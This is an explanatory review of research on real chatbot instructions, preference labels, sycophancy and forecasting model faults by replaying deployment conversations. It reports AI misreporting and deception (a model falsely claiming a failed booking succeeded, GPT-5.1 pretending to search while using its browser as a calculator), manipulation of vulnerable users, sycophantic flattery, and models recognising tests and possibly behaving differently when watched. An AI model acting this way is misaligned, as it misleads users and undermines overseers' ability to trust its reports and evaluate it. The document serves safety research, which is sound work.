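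Zhao and colleagues ran a test that copied messages are less likely to distort. They trained a small Llama 2 model on the opening messages of each collection and measured how well it predicted those in the others. The model trained on WildChat predicted Open Assistant and ShareGPT better than any model that hadn't trained on those collections, which is good evidence of WildChat's breadth.

### What "complex" means in practice

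The encryption exercise from HelpSteer3 is obviously complex, because someone pasted in a task with half a dozen requirements, one of them ambiguous. Other real instructions are short but still difficult. Jin and colleagues print a WildChat conversation in which a user asks how to say "I am also a kid" in Viennese dialect, and then writes "So, how is your day? In Viennese". The user wants another translation, but the second message looks like small talk on its own. In an example from Suh and Chang, another WildChat user asks to turn "the following website" into a PDF but doesn't include a website.

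Users also change their minds, sometimes without admitting it. One user asked for a 2,000-word essay and, on receiving it, complained "i said 2000 + word". A model that checks the first message will find that the user didn't say this, but the complaint makes clear what the user wants now.

Paid writers can supply long documents and lists of constraints, as HelpSteer's did. It is harder to get them to leave out context or change their minds, presumably because people asked to write an instruction make sure a stranger could answer it. Length is a bad measure of how difficult such instructions are to answer. In Jin and colleagues' data, messages in which users try again with feedback average 272 characters, while opening requests average 725, but the shorter messages make sense only with the earlier conversation.

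Many real instructions are simple. Suh and Chang found that between 10% and 13% of conversations in WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT included a message with no clear task, and some WildChat users typed only "Hi". Dataset builders often filter out such messages. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues had a model rate each prompt's complexity from 1 to 5, then sampled the levels evenly, except that they gave the top level double weight. The complexity of the published prompts therefore partly reflects how they were sampled.

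### Whether "real" is one kind of data

If real users' instructions were broadly alike, it would be hard to tell which dataset they came from. Suh and Chang tested this on seven datasets: two releases of WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M, Arena's July 2025 release, ShareGPT, HH-RLHF, and ShareChat, which contains conversations with five chatbots that people had shared by public link. They took 50,000 English conversations from each, deleted giveaways such as the placeholders that LMSYS-Chat-1M uses for names, and replaced every chatbot reply with the same marker. A small language model converted the remaining text into vectors, from which a simple classifier learned to identify each conversation's dataset.

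The classifier correctly identified the source dataset 53.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. It recognised 86% of the HH-RLHF conversations but only 25.7% of those from the newer WildChat release, which it mostly confused with the older one. Tests on pairs of datasets, where guessing gives 50%, show which datasets resemble each other. For three pairs, Suh and Chang repeated the test on subsets matched for topic, task type, follow-up type, number of turns and length.

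| Pair | Accuracy | After matching |
|---|---|---|
| Older and newer WildChat | 62.8% | |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M and Arena 2025 | 77.4% | |
| WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M | 78.7% | 74.9% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT | 83.4% | 77.4% |
| WildChat and ShareGPT | 86.2% | 83.2% |
| ShareGPT and ShareChat | 86.8% | |
| Arena 2025 and HH-RLHF | 96.5% | |
| ShareGPT and HH-RLHF | 97.1% | |

The written-to-order collection differs from the real ones, which supports the usual distinction between them. But the real collections differ from each other nearly as much. The classifier distinguished ShareGPT from ShareChat in 87% of cases, even though both consist of chats that users chose to make public.

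Matching lowered accuracy by only 3 to 6 points, so topics and turn counts explain little of the difference. In a three-way test, accuracy was 38.8% using the number of turns and words, barely above the 33.3% expected by chance, but 68.8% using the opening message alone. People therefore phrase their first requests differently across the sources, before any model has answered. However, the matching equalised only each category's share and the average length, so long programming requests could still be common in one dataset and rare in another.

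Suh and Chang can't say what causes these signatures, because the sites differed in their users, what they offered and when they ran. Time alone may account for some of the differences, since LMSYS-Chat-1M and the Arena release come largely from the same website, two years apart.

### Models that imitate users

Developers increasingly train user models, which write the user's side of a conversation, so that they can train and test chatbots without people. Suh and Chang trained one on each dataset and gave them all the same goals. Even so, a classifier trained only on real conversations correctly identified which of two datasets a user model had learned from in 59% to 75% of cases, based on the conversations it produced.

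The data used to train a user model affects test results. The researchers had each user model present 100 school mathematics problems to two chatbots, revealing each problem over several short messages. Qwen 2.5 14B solved 9.6% with the user model trained on the older WildChat release and 26.8% with the one trained on ShareChat. The comparison between the chatbots also depended on the user model. With the WildChat user model, Qwen and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B were about level, at 9.6% and 10.0%. With the ShareGPT user model, Qwen led by 24.8% to 14.4%, and the margins of error for the two gaps don't overlap.

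The user model trained on HH-RLHF predicted its own kind of data better than the other user models predicted theirs, but it was the worst at predicting each of the other six datasets. Suh and Chang suggest that crowdworkers' prompts are formulaic, so they are easy to imitate but prepare a model poorly for other people's prompts. They also found that developers who have some conversations from their intended users can partly remedy this by using a classifier to pick out similar ones from other datasets. For three of the seven datasets, training on these conversations worked better than training on twice as many random ones.

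### Whom the collections represent

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* is the best check on WildChat because it compares WildChat's users with about 12,000 randomly sampled users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. The table gives the share of conversations on four subjects.

| Subject | Copilot, active 1–10 days | Copilot, active 26 days or more | WildChat, active 1–10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
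| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Even WildChat's occasional users resemble Copilot's heaviest users more than its ordinary ones, and they turn to programming and creative writing much more than those heavy users do. Simple factual questions made up about half of Copilot users' tasks at the end of the study, but only 17% of WildChat users' tasks. The paper suggests that WildChat attracted unusually skilled users because it ran on Hugging Face, a site for people who work with AI models. The comparison is imperfect because Copilot belongs to a search engine, which invites quick questions, and the Copilot sample covers only the English interface.

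*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that none of the public collections is a random sample. People chose the site, accepted its terms and, for ShareChat, decided to publish a link. The paper therefore compares how political talk differs between sites but doesn't estimate how many AI users discuss politics. Combining collections improves coverage, and the AI Observatory, described in MIT Media Lab's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, pools seven gathered with people's consent. But several groups of volunteers are still not a random sample of the public.

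Companies can sample their own users at random. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) analyses a random sample of 249,834 conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai over two weeks in April and May 2026. Anthropic ran the analysis with Clio, which summarises and groups conversations, so other developers get statistics about the instructions but not the instructions themselves. The study also leaves out Claude Code and Claude Cowork, the products in which Claude works as an agent. The seven datasets that Suh and Chang compared consist of chats too. They are evidence of how people question a chatbot, but a weak guide to how people now hand over work to an agent.

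## What do people's choices reward?

A preference label records which response someone chose but not why, and a reward model doesn't explain the choice either. Movva and colleagues developed a method for finding human-readable patterns in these choices and applied it to seven datasets, including Arena, HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment.

### From a pair of responses to a readable feature

The method begins without the labels. An OpenAI model turns the meaning of each response into a vector of numbers, and the researchers subtract one vector from the other:

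$$e_\Delta = e_{r_A} - e_{r_B}$$

The resulting vector captures how the two responses differ, but a reader can't interpret its individual numbers. Movva and colleagues therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rewrites a vector as a set of features, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from them. Because it can use so few features per pair, it rebuilds the vectors most accurately when each feature stands for a difference that recurs across many pairs. The researchers use 32 features per dataset, of which about four are nonzero for a typical pair. A feature is positive if response A has more of it and negative if response B does.

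Suppose a user asks for a three-day plan for Lisbon. Response A gives a plan under headings, and response B first asks about the budget. A feature for headings and lists would be positive, a feature for asking questions would be negative, and nearly all others would be zero.

The features come without names, so GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the responses differ. GPT-5 mini then judges which response in each of 300 other pairs better fits the description. The researchers keep a description only if these judgements correlate with the feature's values. On average, they keep about 20 of the 32.

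The features at this stage are what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences: differences that the pairs contain and that labels could therefore reveal a taste for. To find the expressed preferences, the ones that annotators actually show, the researchers bring in the labels and fit a regression for each feature:

$$\Pr(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell_\Delta)$$

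Here *z*<sub>j</sub> is the value of the feature, ℓ<sub>Δ</sub> is the difference in word count, and β<sub>j</sub>, which is unrelated to the β in DPO, measures the strength of the preference. People often favour longer responses, so without the word count the method finds features that mostly stand for length. Since each feature has its own regression, the effects overlap and can't be added together.

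Movva and colleagues report each feature's effect as response A's win rate when A has more of the feature, minus A's win rate when B has more. They randomly assigned which response was A, so an effect of +19 points means that the response with more of the feature wins about 59.5% of the time and the other wins about 40.5%.

The vectors probably don't capture whether an answer is correct, so the researchers removed questions with objectively right answers, such as maths and coding problems. Together, the features predicted choices less well than a trained reward model, scoring 0.672 compared with 0.766 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The features are correlated with people's choices but haven't been shown to cause them, though a reward model can learn from a correlation just as well.

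In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) had a language model read labelled pairs and propose rules that might explain each choice, then kept the rules that best helped a model reproduce the labels. When they reversed a set of human labels, rules drawn from 65 pairs raised GPT-4o's agreement with the reversed labels from 27% to 66% on new pairs. In Movva and colleagues' own comparison, the autoencoder found more than 1.5 times as many significant preferences as this method did, including unsafe ones in Arena that the rules missed.

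### Opposite tastes in different datasets

The table gives some of the effects that Movva and colleagues found, with the share of pairs in which each feature occurs.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Effect on win rate, in points | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate content | −14 | 9% |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
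| HH-RLHF | Gives advice without asking for clarification | +7 | 24% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial subject | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Gives practical steps, not advice on mindset | +17 | 15% |
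| Community Alignment | Stresses sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

Across the datasets, people commonly prefer responses that address the question directly, and they also like visible structure. In Community Alignment, a response in paragraphs beats one in bullet points only about a quarter of the time. Most other preferences depend on the dataset. Flippant jokes help a response on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Arena's voters strongly favour an informal tone, while the largest effect in PRISM is a dislike of informality.

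The datasets conflict most sharply over refusals. In Arena, a response that refuses wins about 34.5% of its comparisons. In HH-RLHF, a response that engages with a violent or illegal request wins about 43%, so the refusal wins about 57%. If the two datasets were mixed equally, refusals would win about 46% of the time, and a reward model would learn almost no preference either way. This is a rough estimate because the two features don't cover the same requests, but developers routinely mix such datasets. Part of the conflict may arise because Arena's voters chose the response they liked, while many of HH-RLHF's crowdworkers had to identify the more harmful one.

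An expressed preference can also depend on which prompts were used. Annotators in Community Alignment strongly disfavored responses that mentioned sustainability. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability wasn't relevant to the questions. Hostility to environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to give lower scores to any response that mentions sustainability, even when the question is about the environment.

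### Reversing harmful votes

Many of Arena's votes against refusals come from pairs in which one model correctly declined a toxic request and the other complied. Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model on Arena's votes and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. It scored 8.9%, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. After they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model, it scored 46.2%, with no significant change on the other subjects.

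This gain is 37 percentage points, although it is written as "+37%" in the paper's summary. The score rose about fivefold, but the corrected model still failed more than half of the safety questions.

The same 1,000 swaps also changed the ranking of chatbots. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points on Arena's rating scale and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. But the corrected labels record what the researchers think visitors should have chosen rather than what they chose. Such corrections can go too far, as Peng and colleagues found when WildReward began to favour needless refusals.

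### Length and citations

Whether people prefer longer answers also depends on the dataset. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed two collections of paired answers to scientific questions, with references. SciArena has 12,249 usable comparisons made by 102 researchers, and ResearchQA has 169 made by people with or working towards doctorates. Four open-weight language models also judged the same pairs.

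To separate the number of citations from their variety, Hou and colleagues measured variety with Shannon entropy:

$$C_D = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of an answer's citations that go to source *i*. Four citations to four different papers score 2, and four citations to the same paper score 0. Each figure below is the change in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, when its lead over the other answer on that measure grows by one standard deviation.

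| Measure | People, SciArena | People, ResearchQA | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of sources | +1.8 | +11.7 | +5.2 to +7.5 on SciArena; clear for two of four on ResearchQA |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 | Varies by model, from no clear effect to −12.8 |
| Citations that don't match the reference list | Not measured | −10.1 | No strong effect |
| Length | No clear effect | +21.4 | Three of the four favour longer answers |

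People therefore like an answer that draws on several sources but isn't crowded with citations, and they notice broken citations. The model judges put more weight on variety of sources than people did in SciArena, and they didn't reliably penalise broken citations. Unlike the human annotators, they couldn't open the sources.

To find out what the judges react to, Hou and colleagues altered the reference lists in ResearchQA and left the answers unchanged. Scrambled titles and wrong dates made all four judges 6 to 20 points less likely to choose an answer. But wrong dates in the past had a larger effect than dates in the future, even though a future date is obviously wrong. The judges evidently respond to how references look, without checking them sensibly.

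Although these results are correlations and ResearchQA is small, they show that replacing people with an LLM judge changes what the labels reward, and that the change depends on the judge.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when it shouldn't. Early evidence that preference data encourages it comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues' *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They had GPT-4 compare the responses in 15,000 HH-RLHF pairs on 23 qualities, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs, and used the results to predict which response the crowdworker had chosen. The predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a large preference model trained on the same data.

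Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response crowdworkers preferred, though no single quality changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Crowdworkers were also more likely to prefer truthful responses, but truthfulness and agreement conflict when the user is wrong.

That study didn't separate deserved agreement from flattery. If a user correctly says that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, the better answer agrees. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to assess whether each user's claim was valid and then grade how far each response agreed with it, from a strong challenge to explicit endorsement. The table shows how often the chosen response was the more agreeable one. The gap is the first row minus the third,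 and the last three rows give the gap for particular kinds of claim.

| | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Chosen response less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
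| Gap, invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Community Alignment's gap is small partly because one model wrote all the answers, which seldom differ in how agreeable they are. When they do differ, the more agreeable answer wins only 52% of the time, compared with 59% in the other two datasets, so Community Alignment's annotators seem less drawn to agreeable answers. Two of the researchers who made this comparison also helped to create Community Alignment.

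Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often concentrated where agreement is appropriate. This conclusion fits HH-RLHF better than Arena. Of the eight kinds of claim in their main breakdown, Arena's gap is largest for invalid moral claims, where agreement does the most harm. Arena's gap also grows from 7.8 points when little is at stake to 16.3 when a lot is, while HH-RLHF's gap shrinks. Some of these groups may be small, since the researchers reported any group with more than 100 comparisons.

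Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also picks the answer, because that person is likely to share the mistaken belief in it. This may explain Arena's result, since its visitors judge answers to their own prompts. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers did too, but they wrote their prompts to order and needn't have believed them. Judging answers to their own prompts lets Arena's visitors tell whether an answer meets their needs, but if the conjecture is right, it also makes them poor judges of whether their own beliefs are wrong.

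### How a small bias grows

A modest tilt in the labels can produce a large change in behaviour. Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases sycophancy when agreeing answers are over-represented among those that the reward model scores highly. In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with a false claim earns a reward *g* higher than every answer that corrects it. If the model agreed with a share *p* of false claims before training, the ideal solution described earlier for reward training gives

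$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{g/\beta}}{p\,e^{g/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

where β is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Suppose that *p* is 20% and that labellers choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time, which corresponds to a *g* of 0.5. With β at 1, the trained model agrees with 29% of false claims. With β at 0.25 it agrees with 65%, and with β at 0.1 it agrees with 97%. Real training stops short of the ideal solution, so these figures exaggerate, but they show why a weak preference in the data doesn't guarantee a weak effect on the model. If labellers prefer the correction, the same formula drives agreement down.

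Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to questions and tested how public reward models scored the answers. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

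They see this as an argument for replacing human labels with written rules or AI oversight, but an experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggests that written rules can cause the same problem. They had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 desirable qualities, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for "supportiveness" told the judge to reward responses that validate the user's views. A small Llama model trained on these instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on instructions that favoured the opposite qualities. The difference is small, and the researchers had searched for qualities likely to produce it. Qualities chosen at random had effects in both directions.

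Preference data can't be the whole explanation for sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from base models, which have had no chat training, to final releases. When a prompt included someone's wrong answer, even the base models shifted towards it, and they shifted further for a professor than for an unreliable source. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, but every later version abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did. This included versions that had only been trained to imitate example responses, and never on preferences.

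### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy in a product involved feedback from ordinary users. OpenAI finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, because the model had started flattering people, endorsing their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

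The thumbs data may not have been the main cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed. OpenAI's account includes no results from training without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that signal mattered.

The failure of the checks before release is better documented. OpenAI had tried the model on a small group of users, tracking their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went with the users' verdict, which it later called the wrong decision. People who compare two answers can report which one they like today, but not how months of flattery will affect them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it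 had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction more weight.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, published five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking system failed and the user couldn't see the error. Admitting the failure drew bad ratings, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about harmful urges such as drug use, and some rewarded the model for encouraging those urges. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage their urges, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

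Adding safety data to the training did little to stop this, and filtering out bad conversations with an LLM judge sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The simulated users were told to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show how common such users are. It does show that an average over all users can hide serious harm to a few.

### Are the choices preferences at all?

All of this analysis assumes that a choice or rating reflects something the person wants. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that it often doesn't. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. They accept that people can usually pick the better of two clearly unequal answers, but they doubt people's judgements about values, such as whether an answer is harmful or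 politically neutral.

Their evidence comes from PRISM, where they found 683 pairs of closely similar prompts and responses rated by the same person. In 20% of these pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They then examined 44 of these inconsistencies in which the prompt, response and model were identical. They attributed 25 to people having no real preference and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54.

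These examples are weaker evidence against preference pairs than against ratings, because someone whose use of the scale changes over time can still choose consistently between two answers. PRISM's slider showed no number, and participants often rated several answers side by side, so a greeting may have scored only 10 because another greeting was friendlier.

In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rate how harmful prompts are. When two prompts meant the same thing but used different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 in one wording and 0 in another. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the least consistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If Ghafouri and colleagues are right, collecting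 more labels won't fix this, because the errors are systematic and averaging removes only random ones. But the scale could produce some of the pattern, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

One remedy is to filter out unreliable annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics, personality and similar traits barely predict who will be inconsistent, so a developer can't screen people in advance and has to show some of them the same item twice. They leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model. Filtering also can't catch someone who consistently reads "helpful" as "comforting" while others read it as "informative". Another remedy is to model annotators' errors in more detail, but Ghafouri and colleagues object that this would treat an answer that reflects no preference as a noisy measurement of a real preference.

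People's stated reasons suggest that many choices are based on actual differences between the answers. Some of Community Alignment's annotators explained their choices in writing, and Movva and colleagues checked 5,000 of these explanations against their features, which they had found without using the explanations. In 60.4% of cases, the explanation matched at least one of the features active in that pair of answers, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. A match doesn't prove that the stated reason was the real one, because people are poor at explaining their own decisions.

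Modelling disagreement between people gives better evidence. Movva and colleagues gave each Community Alignment annotator a personal β for each feature, assuming that these follow a bell curve around a common average. Opinions differed most about layout. Most people prefer lists to paragraphs, but the model estimates that 18% prefer paragraphs. The researchers then estimated a person's taste in layout from up to 16 of their conversations and used it to predict their choices in the others. This improved the predictions by only about 1%, but they could not have improved at all if people's choices about layout were arbitrary. The researchers left political and moral preferences out of this test because a chatbot that adapts to those could keep its users in an echo chamber.

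## Why do alignment researchers want real instructions when they test a model?

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI models behave as people intend, test a model before its release to find out what it will do wrong. They use many invented prompts, and others that made an earlier model fail. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes three weaknesses of such tests.

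Tests that people write cover only the faults that somebody thought of. *Predictive Data Debugging*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, gives an extreme case. Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train the open OLMo models, contains a cluster of requests for stories in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish with the smell. The chosen responses write the scene and the rejected ones decline. A model trained on these pairs with DPO responded enthusiastically to such requests, and it is hard to imagine anyone writing a test for this behavior.

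Tests built to provoke a fault are also a poor guide to how often it occurs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed 16.9% of a set of difficult prompts about graphic violence, but in ordinary ChatGPT use about 14 replies in 100,000 had this fault. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, either better because someone is watching or worse because nothing real is at stake.

### Replaying old conversations

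Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried a simple remedy at OpenAI:

1. Pick a random user message from recent conversations with the current model. Keep the conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Have a model search the new replies for kinds of fault that nobody has listed yet.
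4. Have another model grade each reply for 20 known faults, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool, and count them.
5. After release, grade real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

Suppose the grader finds hateful content in *K* = 50 of *N* = 200,000 replayed conversations. The estimated rate is

$$\hat r = \frac{K+\tfrac12}{N+1} = \frac{50.5}{200{,}001} \approx 25.2 \text{ per } 100{,}000$$

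The added half keeps the estimate above zero when the grader finds nothing, which matters because the researchers measure errors as ratios. A count of 50 varies by about 7 through chance alone, so the rate is uncertain by about 3.5 per 100,000.

The rate of hateful content was 17.8 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2. The forecast for its successor, GPT-5.4, was 25.1, and the rate after release was 39.0. The forecast correctly predicted a rise but was too low by a factor of 1.6, while assuming no change would have been too low by a factor of 2.2.

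The study used about 1.3 million conversations that ChatGPT users had with four GPT-5 models from August 2025 to March 2026. These users had let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files, so the rates cover only part of what people do with these models.

### How good the forecasts were

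The main comparison was with "challenging prompts", which OpenAI already used for its safety reports. These also come from real users, but OpenAI selected them because earlier models had misbehaved on them. The comparison therefore shows the value of a representative sample more than the value of real prompts over invented ones.

| Test | Deployment simulation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of change, where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 right (92%) | Challenging prompts: 7 of 13 (54%) |
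| Direction of change, all cases | 20 of 27 right (74%) | Challenging prompts: 16 of 27 (59%) |
| Closer estimate of GPT-5.4's rates | 6 of 9 faults | Challenging prompts: 3 of 9 |
| Closer estimate of GPT-5.4's rates | 11 of 20 faults | Assuming no change: 9 of 20 |

The 92% is weaker evidence than it looks. Three of the 13 cases concern extremist content, where no model failed any of the challenging prompts, so the challenging-prompt method predicted no change and was counted as wrong each time. The simulation was right each time, but the published rates suggest that its forecasts were based on one to three flagged replies per model. Without these three cases, the simulation is right in 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10.

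A developer also can't know before release which rates will change by half or more. Over all 20 faults, the simulation was no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. It was closer for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed substantially, but for only 3 of the other 9. Still, OpenAI puts the median error over three releases at a factor of 1.5, which is small enough for the forecasts to be useful when rates range from about 1 to several hundred per 100,000. The researchers finalized the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes, and made the forecasts for the other two releases in retrospect.

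Williams and colleagues searched retrospectively for unlisted faults and found one, which they call calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 had learned to use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They conclude that their method would have exposed the fault before release. Their worst forecast was also for this fault. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, down from 11.0 for GPT-5.2, but the actual rate was 35.2.

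To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The users' requests are the same, so any gap between the replayed replies and the real ones must come from the simulation. The simulation caused most of the largest errors, and without its effect the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that they had generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since fixed.

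All these figures depend on the grader, which produces both the forecast and the rate after release. If the grader missed half of all fabricated facts, it would miss them in both, so an accurate forecast doesn't show that the rate itself is right.

### Whether a model can tell that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways, and GPT-5.2 wrote the replies in all three. The traditional tests included coding tasks, exam questions and scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving.

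| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, when asked, calls the conversation a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | Within 2.6 times the real rate | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests |
| The model's reasoning considers how it is being overseen | 0.12% | Within 2.6 times the real rate | 0.84–76.0% |

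The model mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style wording or an instruction to produce a file called "solution.py". When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were usually trying out the chatbot or doing schoolwork.

In this experiment GPT-5.2 continued conversations that it had begun. An unreleased model has to continue an older model's conversations, which could give the test away. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether conversations came from tests or real use. All the judges thought conversations with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 looked the most real. Which model had written the replies explained 11% of the variation in the judges' scores for real conversations. Regenerating up to nine of the latest messages with another model didn't remove the original model's effect. Li and colleagues advise using conversations from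 the same family of models, as OpenAI did, but outsiders can't do this when they test other companies' models on old ChatGPT logs.

Models other than GPT-5.2 can also spot tests. Li and colleagues measured how often each of 12 models would rate a random test as more likely to be a test than a random real conversation. The results ranged from 76% to 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were asked to make this judgment, and they may not think about tests unprompted. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activations of six open-weight models also distinguish test prompts from real ones. In its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI named evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment tests.

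Even researchers who write their own scenarios can use real conversations as a standard for judging how realistic those scenarios are. The UK's AI Security Institute used logs of its staff's work with the coding agent Claude Code this way (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026).

For agents, a real instruction isn't enough to make a test realistic. An agent may read files, run programs and send requests hundreds of times in one task, and the results depend on systems that have changed since the instruction was given. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees. A GPT-5.4 judge was then shown pairs of real and simulated sessions and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated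 session only 11.6% of the time. Once the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### A version for outsiders

Independent researchers can't see ChatGPT's recent conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. Forecasts based on WildChat for three GPT-5 models were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better on a given fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

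That is modest, but it is more than one might expect from conversations two or three years old. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that people's ordinary questions from WildChat triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, although the models in the original conversations didn't have this habit.

WildChat worked worst for technical and agentic behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll put six faults in this group, including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, and report errors about 37 times larger than for the other faults. That ratio must use a different kind of average from their other results, because they give a mean error of only 3.6 times for all eight faults of honesty and conduct, including these six. The weakness is easy to explain, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at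 most two user messages and 3% were only a greeting. Outsiders also can't read a model's private reasoning, though hiding it from the grader raised the average error only from 3.6 to 4.0 times.

Sheahan and Carroll then compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, using GPT-5.4 to check the responses for any kind of misalignment. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in wholly invented conversations. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order.

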